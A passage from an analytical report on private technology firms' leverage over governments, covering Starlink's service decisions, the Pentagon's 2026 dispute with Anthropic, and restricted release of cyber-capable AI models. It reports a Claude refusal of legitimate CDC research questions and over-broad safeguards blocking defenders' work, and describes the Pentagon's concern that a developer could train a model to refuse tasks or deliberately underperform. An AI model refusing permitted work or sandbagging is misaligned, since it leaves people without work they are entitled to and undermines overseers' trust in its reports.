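People also depend on Starlink where Washington has shown less interest. In Sudan, which has been at war since 2023, residents use it to reach the outside world. Semafor cites a Sudanese journalist who wrote that they are in no position to hate Musk, even though he led cuts to American aid that badly hurt the country. In Myanmar, rebels and criminal compounds that run online scams both use Starlink to get around internet blocks. In October 2025 a Starlink executive, Lauren Dreyer, said the company had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected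 scam centres. SpaceX was acting against serious crime, but it alone decided which terminals were close enough to a suspected scam centre to lose service.

Starlink helped people under a blackout, but their access depended on SpaceX's discretion. A rule requiring SpaceX to obey whichever government controls the territory would have ended the service in Iran when protesters most needed it. Requiring formal notice and an appeal before each decision might also have been too slow. But the people using the terminals had no assurance that the service would continue, and they bore most of the danger. Iran jammed the signals, seized equipment and made using Starlink a crime. The Space Review did not claim that Starlink access caused the protests or determined their outcome.

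### The dispute over Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it and has not ruled out taking it by force. The island relies heavily on undersea cables that ships could cut before or during an attack. American troops stationed there would then need satellite links. On 24 February 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Musk that several sources had told the committee Starshield was inactive in and around Taiwan.

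Gallagher argued that this might breach SpaceX's contract with the Pentagon, which he said required "global access" to Starshield. He asked for a briefing by 8 March, according to Newsio's *House China committee demands Elon Musk open SpaceX Starshield internet* (2024). The Pentagon said it had no information to provide about the letter. SpaceX replied that it was "in full compliance with all of its US government contracts", as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Refutes Claim It’s Withholding Starshield in Taiwan* (2024) reported.

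SpaceX's reply did not address whether the service worked in Taiwan. Gallagher's sources could have been right about the missing coverage and SpaceX right about the contract if, for example, global access meant the Pentagon could order coverage anywhere but had not ordered any in Taiwan. As the customer, the Pentagon could have clarified this.

Gallagher's suspicion had a basis in Musk's other business. Tesla, which Musk runs, built about 852,000 vehicles in Shanghai in 2025, according to *Taiwan Opens Door to Foreign Satellite Providers* (Casper, 2026). In 2023, Musk angered Taiwanese officials by comparing Taiwan's relationship to China with Hawaii's to the United States. China may not need to threaten him privately, since Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, warned in the state-run Global Times that providing Starlink to Taiwan for military use could hurt Musk's core business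 in China.

There is also a less political explanation for the absence of ordinary Starlink service in Taiwan. Taiwanese law capped a foreign investor's direct stake in a telecommunications company at 49 per cent, while SpaceX insisted on full ownership of its local business. *Taiwan opens door to Starlink* (Chung, 2026) reports that talks collapsed over this in 2021. Starlink's absence therefore cannot serve as evidence that Musk was protecting Tesla. The ownership rule does not settle the question about Starshield, however, because the US military would have used that service under its own contract.

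Taiwan's legislature removed an obstacle to Starlink on 21 July 2026 by allowing exemptions from the ownership cap, subject to security and public interest checks. Starlink has said that Taiwan is not a high priority. Taiwan already works with OneWeb, the European low-orbit network, but Chieh Chung of the Association of Strategic Foresight, a Taipei military think tank, told a newspaper that in wartime OneWeb would probably support only core military communications and some government agencies. Taiwan is therefore seeking more capacity while trying to avoid Ukraine's dependence on Starlink.

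After the October slowdown in Ukraine, an analyst at the same think tank warned that political or commercial considerations could interrupt even a service the US government pays for, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *慎防星鏈被關！分析師籲台灣借鏡烏克蘭 避免關鍵通訊依賴單一業者*. He recommended that Taiwan use several suppliers, satellites in different orbits and a network of its own. By November, Taiwan's space agency was advancing plans for a multinational constellation of more than 300 satellites, Aviation Week reported in *Citing Starlink Problems, Taiwan Pushes 300-Sat Multinational Network*. Taiwan's armed forces do not yet use Starlink, so Taiwan, unlike Ukraine, can make these choices before they depend on it.

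### Starlink in trade and minerals negotiations

In 2025 the US government used its bargaining power on Starlink's behalf. Leaked State Department documents showed Secretary of State Marco Rubio pushing officials to seek approvals for satellite services during trade talks, often mentioning Starlink by name. The political theorist Alina Utrata describes these documents in *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) and gives the example of Lesotho, a small country in southern Africa that granted Starlink its first satellite internet licence after Trump set a 50 per cent tariff on the country's goods.

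The sequence suggests that Lesotho hoped the licence would help it in Washington, but it does not prove that the tariff secured the licence. Starlink had applied before Trump announced the tariff, and he paused the full rate a week later. Governments also routinely promote their companies abroad. This case was unusual because officials were pressing foreign governments to do business with a colleague, Musk, who was then running the Trump administration's programme of spending cuts. It was also unusual because each licence brought another country onto a network that the US government had already used for its own purposes. Utrata argues that such dependence on American infrastructure is itself useful to the US government.

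Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine's access to Starlink if Kyiv did not agree to a deal on its critical minerals. Musk called the report false. *One Man Controls Whether an Army Can Talk*, from the newsletter readbelowgrade, also recounts the alleged threat and his denial, but dates the report a year late. In March 2025 Rubio said that nobody had threatened to cut Ukraine off, and Musk promised that Starlink would never turn off its terminals there, however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy.

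Ukraine signed a minerals agreement that April without losing service. No public evidence shows whether fear of a cutoff affected its terms. Such a threat could work without SpaceX's agreement, as long as Ukrainian negotiators believed that Washington could get that agreement. Musk's promise also left room for other restrictions. The speed limit of October 2026 did not turn off any terminals, but it made many of them useless for their purpose.

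The suspicion returned with the speed limits of November 2026, which Ukraine reported while American envoys were meeting Putin. *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026) reports that some Ukrainians believed the limits were meant to make Kyiv accept Russian demands for territory. Even if SpaceX was right that it had changed nothing, this belief could have weakened Ukraine's negotiating position.

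### Why Brazil could make Starlink comply

Brazil's dispute with Musk began with X, the social media platform he owned. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacks on democracy. X refused and accumulated fines. In August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, leaving no legal representative in the country. Moraes then froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts to secure payment of X's fines, reasoning that the two companies belonged to one economic group under Musk's control.

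On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X throughout Brazil. Starlink at first told the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, that it would not comply until the court unfroze its accounts. On 3 September it said that it would block X, although it still called the freeze illegal. Ten days later Moraes had about 11 million reais (roughly $2 million) transferred from Starlink's accounts towards X's fines, and he lifted the freeze. X met the court's conditions and returned in October.

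Holding Starlink responsible for X's conduct was open to serious objection, because the two were separate companies with different investors. Starlink also said the court had frozen its money without due process. The objection that the companies were separate would be weaker today, because SpaceX now owns X. In 2024, though, Brazil won partly because the court acted against Starlink, which had more to lose than X, the company that had disobeyed its orders.

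Starlink had about 250,000 customers in Brazil and could not collect their payments normally while its accounts were frozen. The regulator, Anatel, could revoke Starlink's licence to operate and seize the equipment at its 23 ground stations in the country. Lasers between satellites might have carried some traffic to stations elsewhere, but SpaceX would still have lost a large and growing market. A shutdown would also have hurt Brazil, where remote communities, schools and parts of the army used the service, but the country could have endured it.

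Ukraine could also have frozen accounts or withdrawn a licence, but its own soldiers would have suffered first if SpaceX had responded by leaving. Foreign donors and the US government pay for much of the service, so Kyiv cannot press the company by withholding that money. Switching providers would also take Ukraine too long for a threat to leave to be convincing. *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard, quoted the satellite consultant Christian von der Ropp as saying that switching to OneWeb would mean replacing thousands of terminals. He added that OneWeb's terminals cost more, weigh more and draw more power, which limits their use at the front.

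Iran lacked Brazil's leverage because Starlink had no licence there to revoke and no bank accounts or ground stations to seize. The Iranian government could only jam the signal and punish users. Brazil was in a stronger position because SpaceX wanted access to its market and the Brazilian state could manage without SpaceX.

The Brazilian court succeeded in making Starlink block a website, which the company could do without giving up its business. Forcing it to keep serving an army would be harder. Brazil could seize ground stations, but it could not use them to run satellites that SpaceX controls from the United States. Financial penalties might still persuade the company to restore service, but probably not within the hours that a unit under attack can wait.

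### How far this is American policy

In most of the known interventions outside Ukraine, the US government carried out its policy through SpaceX, a private firm. It identified the users to cut off in Lebanon and Yemen, asked for service in Iran, and pressed trading partners to license the network. Musk's fee waivers in Iran and Venezuela were more independent, but they also served American aims. None of these cases shows SpaceX openly defying a firm request from the US government. Taiwan could be an exception, if Gallagher's sources were right and the Pentagon had asked for coverage.

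The Space Review describes the relationship as "strategic outsourcing", in which democratic governments welcome what private networks achieve in a crisis but leave political responsibility with the company. The Reuters report suggests that American officials were more active. They shared intelligence, moved terminals across borders and asked for particular changes. Rubio said during the October dispute that a president cannot tell a private company what to do, but the report makes this seem incomplete. A president may lack the authority to give SpaceX an order, but SpaceX had often done what administrations of both parties asked.

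SpaceX also has leverage over Washington. Dawn's *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026), which drew on Reuters, reports that SpaceX raised the Pentagon's price while the US military was using the company's network to guide attack drones against Iran that year. Company executives argued that the Pentagon had been paying about $5,000 per terminal for a tier of service worth closer to $25,000. A supplier may reasonably charge more for a more demanding use, and the article reports no threat to stop the service. But the Pentagon was bargaining during a war with a company it could not quickly replace.

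SpaceX therefore has the most discretion where Washington has no settled position, or where it needs the company too much to insist on one. Armand Musey, a satellite industry consultant quoted by NDTV, said that outsiders cannot tell whether Musk's decisions come from his personal quirks or from someone else's influence. Foreign governments have to deal with both possibilities. Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 Zelensky asked Trump and other American officials to help Ukraine get Musk's permission to use Starlink to guide strikes inside Russia. An administration opposed to the strikes could have encouraged Musk to refuse.

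## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In the Starlink cases, the US government usually got what it asked of SpaceX. But in early 2026 Anthropic, which supplied the US military with its Claude AI models, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by barring the company from its contracts. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it could do so.

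### Claude in classified use

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon added Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified settings (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, 2026). Military users used Claude through Amazon's top-secret cloud and through software from Palantir, a data analysis company.

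Anthropic had less control over this version than a developer has over a model on its own servers. Once it handed a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update Claude, Anthropic had to train and supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving. This account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut in court.

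Anthropic's usage policy for Claude was looser for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing either ban. If the Pentagon had broken one, Anthropic might not have found out, and it could only have complained of a breach of contract.

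### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous killing.

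Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

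A model's developer is well placed to make the technical argument about reliability, but the main argument about surveillance is political. If the law permits surveillance that Anthropic considers dangerous, Anthropic is asking for a stricter rule than Congress has passed. A company may refuse to take part in lawful activity it thinks is wrong, but it has no special authority to decide what the government may do.

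### The missile question and the Venezuela raid

The two sides disagree about how Amodei answered a hypothetical question from Michael in early December 2025. Michael asked whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse if Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exemption for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence.

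Michael repeated his version in a court declaration, saying that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. Both accounts could be partly right, because a company might offer a standing exemption for missile defence and also suggest a call for unforeseen emergencies. But if the spokesman described the drafts correctly, the contract would have settled the missile case in advance. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

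A second incident alarmed the Pentagon more. In early January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's ruler, in a raid. An Anthropic employee then asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic described the inquiry as routine, but a Palantir executive took it as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Michael recalled on a podcast that he had imagined Claude failing or refusing in the next such operation, with American troops at risk. He took the problem to Hegseth, and called it a "whoa moment" for the department's leaders, who realised that they depended on one software provider with no alternative.

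Nothing in the court record shows that Anthropic tried to stop the use it had asked about. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. But his assurance could not change the fact that one employee's question had been enough to make the Pentagon doubt its access to Claude.

### The deadline of 27 February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

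Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's product from military contracts. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. A senior official told Albergotti that the Pentagon would do both.

Judge Lin later treated these threats as inconsistent, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that Claude endangered it. The Pentagon would hardly force Anthropic to keep supplying models that it seriously believed the company might sabotage, even if its dependence on Claude made it afraid of losing access. Albergotti expected the Pentagon to use the Defense Production Act and thought Anthropic might challenge that in court by arguing that the law did not cover software.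 Hegseth carried out the other threat, so no court had to decide whether it did.

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

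The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs cancelled or suspended their access within a week. The Pentagon's negotiations continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new contract language.

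### The phase-out during the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran just after the deadline. American forces were using Claude to help identify targets and kept using it after the ban. Amodei said he did not want to deprive troops of important tools during major combat, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's chief information officer told its units on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September. On 11 September, officials still expected to need until October to move all classified work off them (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing Claude would therefore take the Pentagon about seven months. Michael acknowledged in March that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department, and said that rival companies had been slower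 to send engineers to work alongside their customers.

During those months the military relied in combat on a supplier it had officially called a threat to national security. This is awkward for the government's case, but it also supports Michael's original worry, because the Pentagon would have had no equally well integrated replacement if Anthropic had been able and willing to withdraw Claude in March.

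### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified work. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that OpenAI had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and later had to amend its agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he had rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In a leaked internal note, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for not praising Trump. He later apologised for the note.

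Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received.

Ma described OpenAI's arrangement as similar to Anthropic's. If that is right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. But OpenAI's clause on surveillance may only record the government's promise to obey existing law, which would give the company no say beyond that law. Anthropic wanted its ban to hold even if the law allowed the activity. Without the full text of both agreements, their similar aims do not show that the Pentagon treated the companies unequally.

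The Pentagon also brought in Musk's xAI and was seeking approval for Google's models. Michael said he wanted all of them on the same terms because he needed redundancy.

### What the designation covered

Hegseth's post announced a total ban on commerce between Anthropic and military contractors, which went further than any law he later cited. The ban could have forced a company like Microsoft to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, but government lawyers backed away from it in court. The post has no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

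The formal designation relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems through global supply chains. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, command or weapons. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives agencies a similar power but defines risk more broadly.

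| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must that person have a hostile purpose? | Yes, the California court ruled | No, the appeals court majority ruled |
| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

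The government had previously reserved such measures for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* cites Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Other agencies restricted those two companies under different powers.

Even in its narrower form, the designation left contractors unsure what they could do. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets and missiles, said it would look to other suppliers. After the appeals court's ruling, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advised contractors that the restriction covers work done to perform a government contract. Whether it also covers a contractor's general office work will depend on the case. Contractors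 do not have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

### The case for each side

Michael made the Pentagon's case most fully, arguing that a commander who relies on a model needs to know it will work in the next operation. A supplier that disapproves of a war could train its next model to refuse certain tasks, or deliberately make it perform badly, and its customer might not notice until lives depended on the model. An official told Albergotti that nobody can run tactical operations by exception, meaning that soldiers cannot stop to ask whether a task falls under a company's rule. The department is already bound by law, and voters can hold the president responsible for how it fights, but they cannot remove Amodei.

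In a television interview on 20 November, Michael also said that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, which are much of what defence contractors do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduced this argument. These prohibitions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic kept in the negotiations. He may have been thinking of the ordinary commercial policy, which is stricter and which some contractors might have to accept if they bought Claude directly.

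The Pentagon's fear of sudden withdrawal had less factual support. Michael wrote in his memorandum supporting the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of operations. The government dropped the claim that Anthropic could do this to deployed models, but kept the claim that it could build its own judgements into a model before delivery. Every developer can do that, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. Pentagon testing reduces the danger, though a model might pass its tests and still fail in a situation the testers did not anticipate. Using several suppliers would also reduce it, and Michael was already arranging that.

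Anthropic's case rests on how it set its limits. It wrote them into its terms before the Pentagon began relying on Claude, and the military worked under them for about two years while praising the product. The limits covered broad kinds of use, and Anthropic never applied them selectively to particular operations. It could not interrupt a mission, and the department could buy from another supplier if it disliked the terms. In March, Lin wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

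The Pentagon's freedom to switch suppliers was of limited use in February, because no other model was ready to take over Claude's classified work. A customer that needs months to switch has to live with its supplier's terms until then. But the Pentagon had agreed to those terms, and its dependence on Anthropic gave it a reason to find alternatives without by itself entitling it to rewrite the contract.

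Many critics of the ban objected only to the government's part in the dispute. Former defence officials and retired military leaders wrote to Congress that the designation was meant for companies beholden to the Chinese or Russian government. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former Federal Trade Commission official, called it overreach that would hurt the American AI industry and the military. Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main competitors, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

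Others opposed both the company's veto and the government's retaliation. Albergotti quotes an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, which argued that the worst problem was "that this negotiation is happening at all". On this view, Congress should decide when the military may use AI for surveillance or killing. Then a private company would not be the only obstacle to a dangerous use, and the government would have no reason to punish it for being an obstacle. But Congress had passed no such rules by the time the Pentagon demanded an answer, so Anthropic had to choose that week between keeping its own limits and having none beyond existing law.

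### The rulings in California and Washington

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because a different court reviews designations under each law. In California, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. The injunction left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

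Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a risk. The government's entire rationale was Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. The memorandum did not discuss any less intrusive measures, though the law required Hegseth to find that none were reasonably available. Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk.

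Lin also noted that the government kept seeking Anthropic's help. In April, White House officials and Amodei discussed cooperating on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities that Anthropic was releasing to selected users. The National Security Agency reportedly began using it around the same time. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software vulnerabilities. Agencies therefore had a reason to want the model, but his comment doesn't explain why they would trust a supplier that the Pentagon had accused of being a potential saboteur.

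The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic's training could produce a model that refused military tasks, even if the company could not access or change the model after delivery, and no finding of hostility was needed. The judges cited a 2025 incident in which Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

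The disease researchers had been using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model can unexpectedly refuse legitimate government work, which is a concern for a commander. It doesn't show that Anthropic would cause a refusal on purpose, but the majority read the law as not requiring such intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like the older law, required malicious intent.

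The courts' different readings of the two laws are compatible because the laws use different words, but their findings about motive conflict. The appeals court saw no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms was clearly one cause, since Hegseth had set a deadline for accepting them. But in his memorandum, Michael counted Anthropic's behaviour in the press as part of the risk, which is hard to reconcile with the appeals court's conclusion. The evidence on this point better supports Lin's finding.

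The majority's reading could reach well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. When Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, it similarly warned that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

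The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Congress might also change the law. A defence bill under discussion in July would have prohibited the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms (*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, 2026).

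For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under FASCSA, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Anthropic had told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but on 19 November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The injunction had protected it from the worst of the measures for most of the year, so the share sale does not show how they would have affected a company without a court order, or a smaller one.

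### Comparison with the Starlink cases

The Pentagon knew Anthropic's limits from the start, and the dispute began when it asked to remove them. Ukraine learned of Starlink's October 2026 speed limit only when its drones lost their connection. A military that knows of a restriction in advance can plan around it or choose another supplier. Michael's account of the missile conversation matters because a duty to telephone Anthropic during an attack would have left the Pentagon as uncertain as Ukraine was about whether it could act. Written terms also help only if the provider applies them consistently. Musk invoked Starlink's terms in October 2026, after Ukraine had used the service in combat for years.

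The Pentagon had no ready substitute for Claude in January 2026, but it found other suppliers within weeks and could pay for the move. Ukraine could not switch as easily, and it had no assurance that Starshield would work normally in the meantime. Seven months is still a long time in a war. The Pentagon managed its transition because Anthropic kept supplying Claude throughout, and because the company could not have switched off the deployed models anyway.

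The two cases also differ in which side applied the pressure. In Ukraine, SpaceX restricted service to a user that had almost no power over it, either on Musk's initiative or because the White House wanted it to. Anthropic refused to sign new terms but did not withdraw its service, and the Pentagon threatened to compel it, barred it from contracts and told Anthropic's other customers to leave. The Pentagon could do this because it is part of the government that regulates Anthropic. Brazil also used state power against a provider when it froze Starlink's accounts, but it was enforcing court orders, whereas Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term before any court had considered the matter.

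## AI developers' choices about who gets models and computing

The Pentagon already had Claude when it argued with Anthropic over how to use it. Other customers have faced decisions about whether they could have a model at all. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to chosen organisations, OpenAI withheld the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 because of a US government order. OpenAI also announced that it would stop supplying the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it, but later reversed the decision. SpaceX is now an AI developer and rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

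### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared it would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model that customers could not buy, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

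Anthropic gave access to the model to members of Project Glasswing, a group it assembled to repair important software. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations also took part. Members used the model to search their own code, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's own count in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), though a flaw remains a risk until someone repairs it. Anthropic then opened the programme to about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements.

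All eleven named partners are American, and none is a government, though Anthropic worked with the US government for several weeks before the expansion, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos by April. A foreign government outside the group could not search its own systems with the model and had to rely on the companies in it to repair the products it used.

At first, an excluded organisation could do little except ask Anthropic for a place. Anthropic has since divided the programme into three tiers, and security teams can apply for the level of access that suits their work. This makes admission more orderly, but Anthropic still decides who gets in, and no outside body is known to review its refusals.

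### Whose systems are defended first

A tool that finds software flaws helps attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can use it the same day, while a defender has to find as many as possible, write and test repairs, and get users to install them. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone at once, attackers could have had the advantage for months. Giving it to defenders first shortens that period, and keeping the group small also makes misuse or theft easier to notice.

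Giving large technology companies access first also made sense. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the software on most of the world's phones and personal computers, and Linux runs most of its servers. Fixing a flaw in this software also protects hospitals and ministries that have never had access to the model.

But this works much better for common products than for software an organisation wrote for itself. A repair to Windows does not fix flaws in a tax office's own database or a power company's control system. JPMorganChase could search its own code for flaws, while a competing bank outside the group faced the same attackers without that help. Amazon and Google, two of the named partners, are large investors in Anthropic. Nothing shows that Anthropic chose them for that reason, and any sensible list would have included both. But a public agency drawing up the same list would normally have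 to explain its criteria and answer complaints from those it left out.

Foreign governments also have reason for concern because the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. The same model could help it attack a country that couldn't use the model to defend itself. An exclusive hacking capability would also help someone trying to take power in their own country.

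These objections count more against letting Anthropic choose alone than against restricted release itself. The safety argument supports a delay, and a delay does more harm the longer it lasts. About two months after the restricted release, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with similar capabilities, to the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. This gave defenders outside Glasswing a much stronger model than they had before, but the safeguards also blocked some of the cybersecurity work that Glasswing members could do.

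### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted particular functions instead of the whole model. At the start of September 2026 it said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. It gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber functions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

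This approach leaves fewer people out, because a business can use Astra for its other work even if OpenAI does not trust it with hacking tools. But a defender testing a network and a criminal preparing to attack it may ask the same question, so safeguards based on the request will sometimes block the defender. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with Fable 5, whose safeguards many users had called too broad.

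OpenAI wrote the framework, assessed the model and chose the testers. Publishing the framework makes the decision more predictable than one made in private, but a security company that OpenAI turns down still has to persuade OpenAI to change its mind.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. It also gave a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version of the same model without those safeguards, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains.

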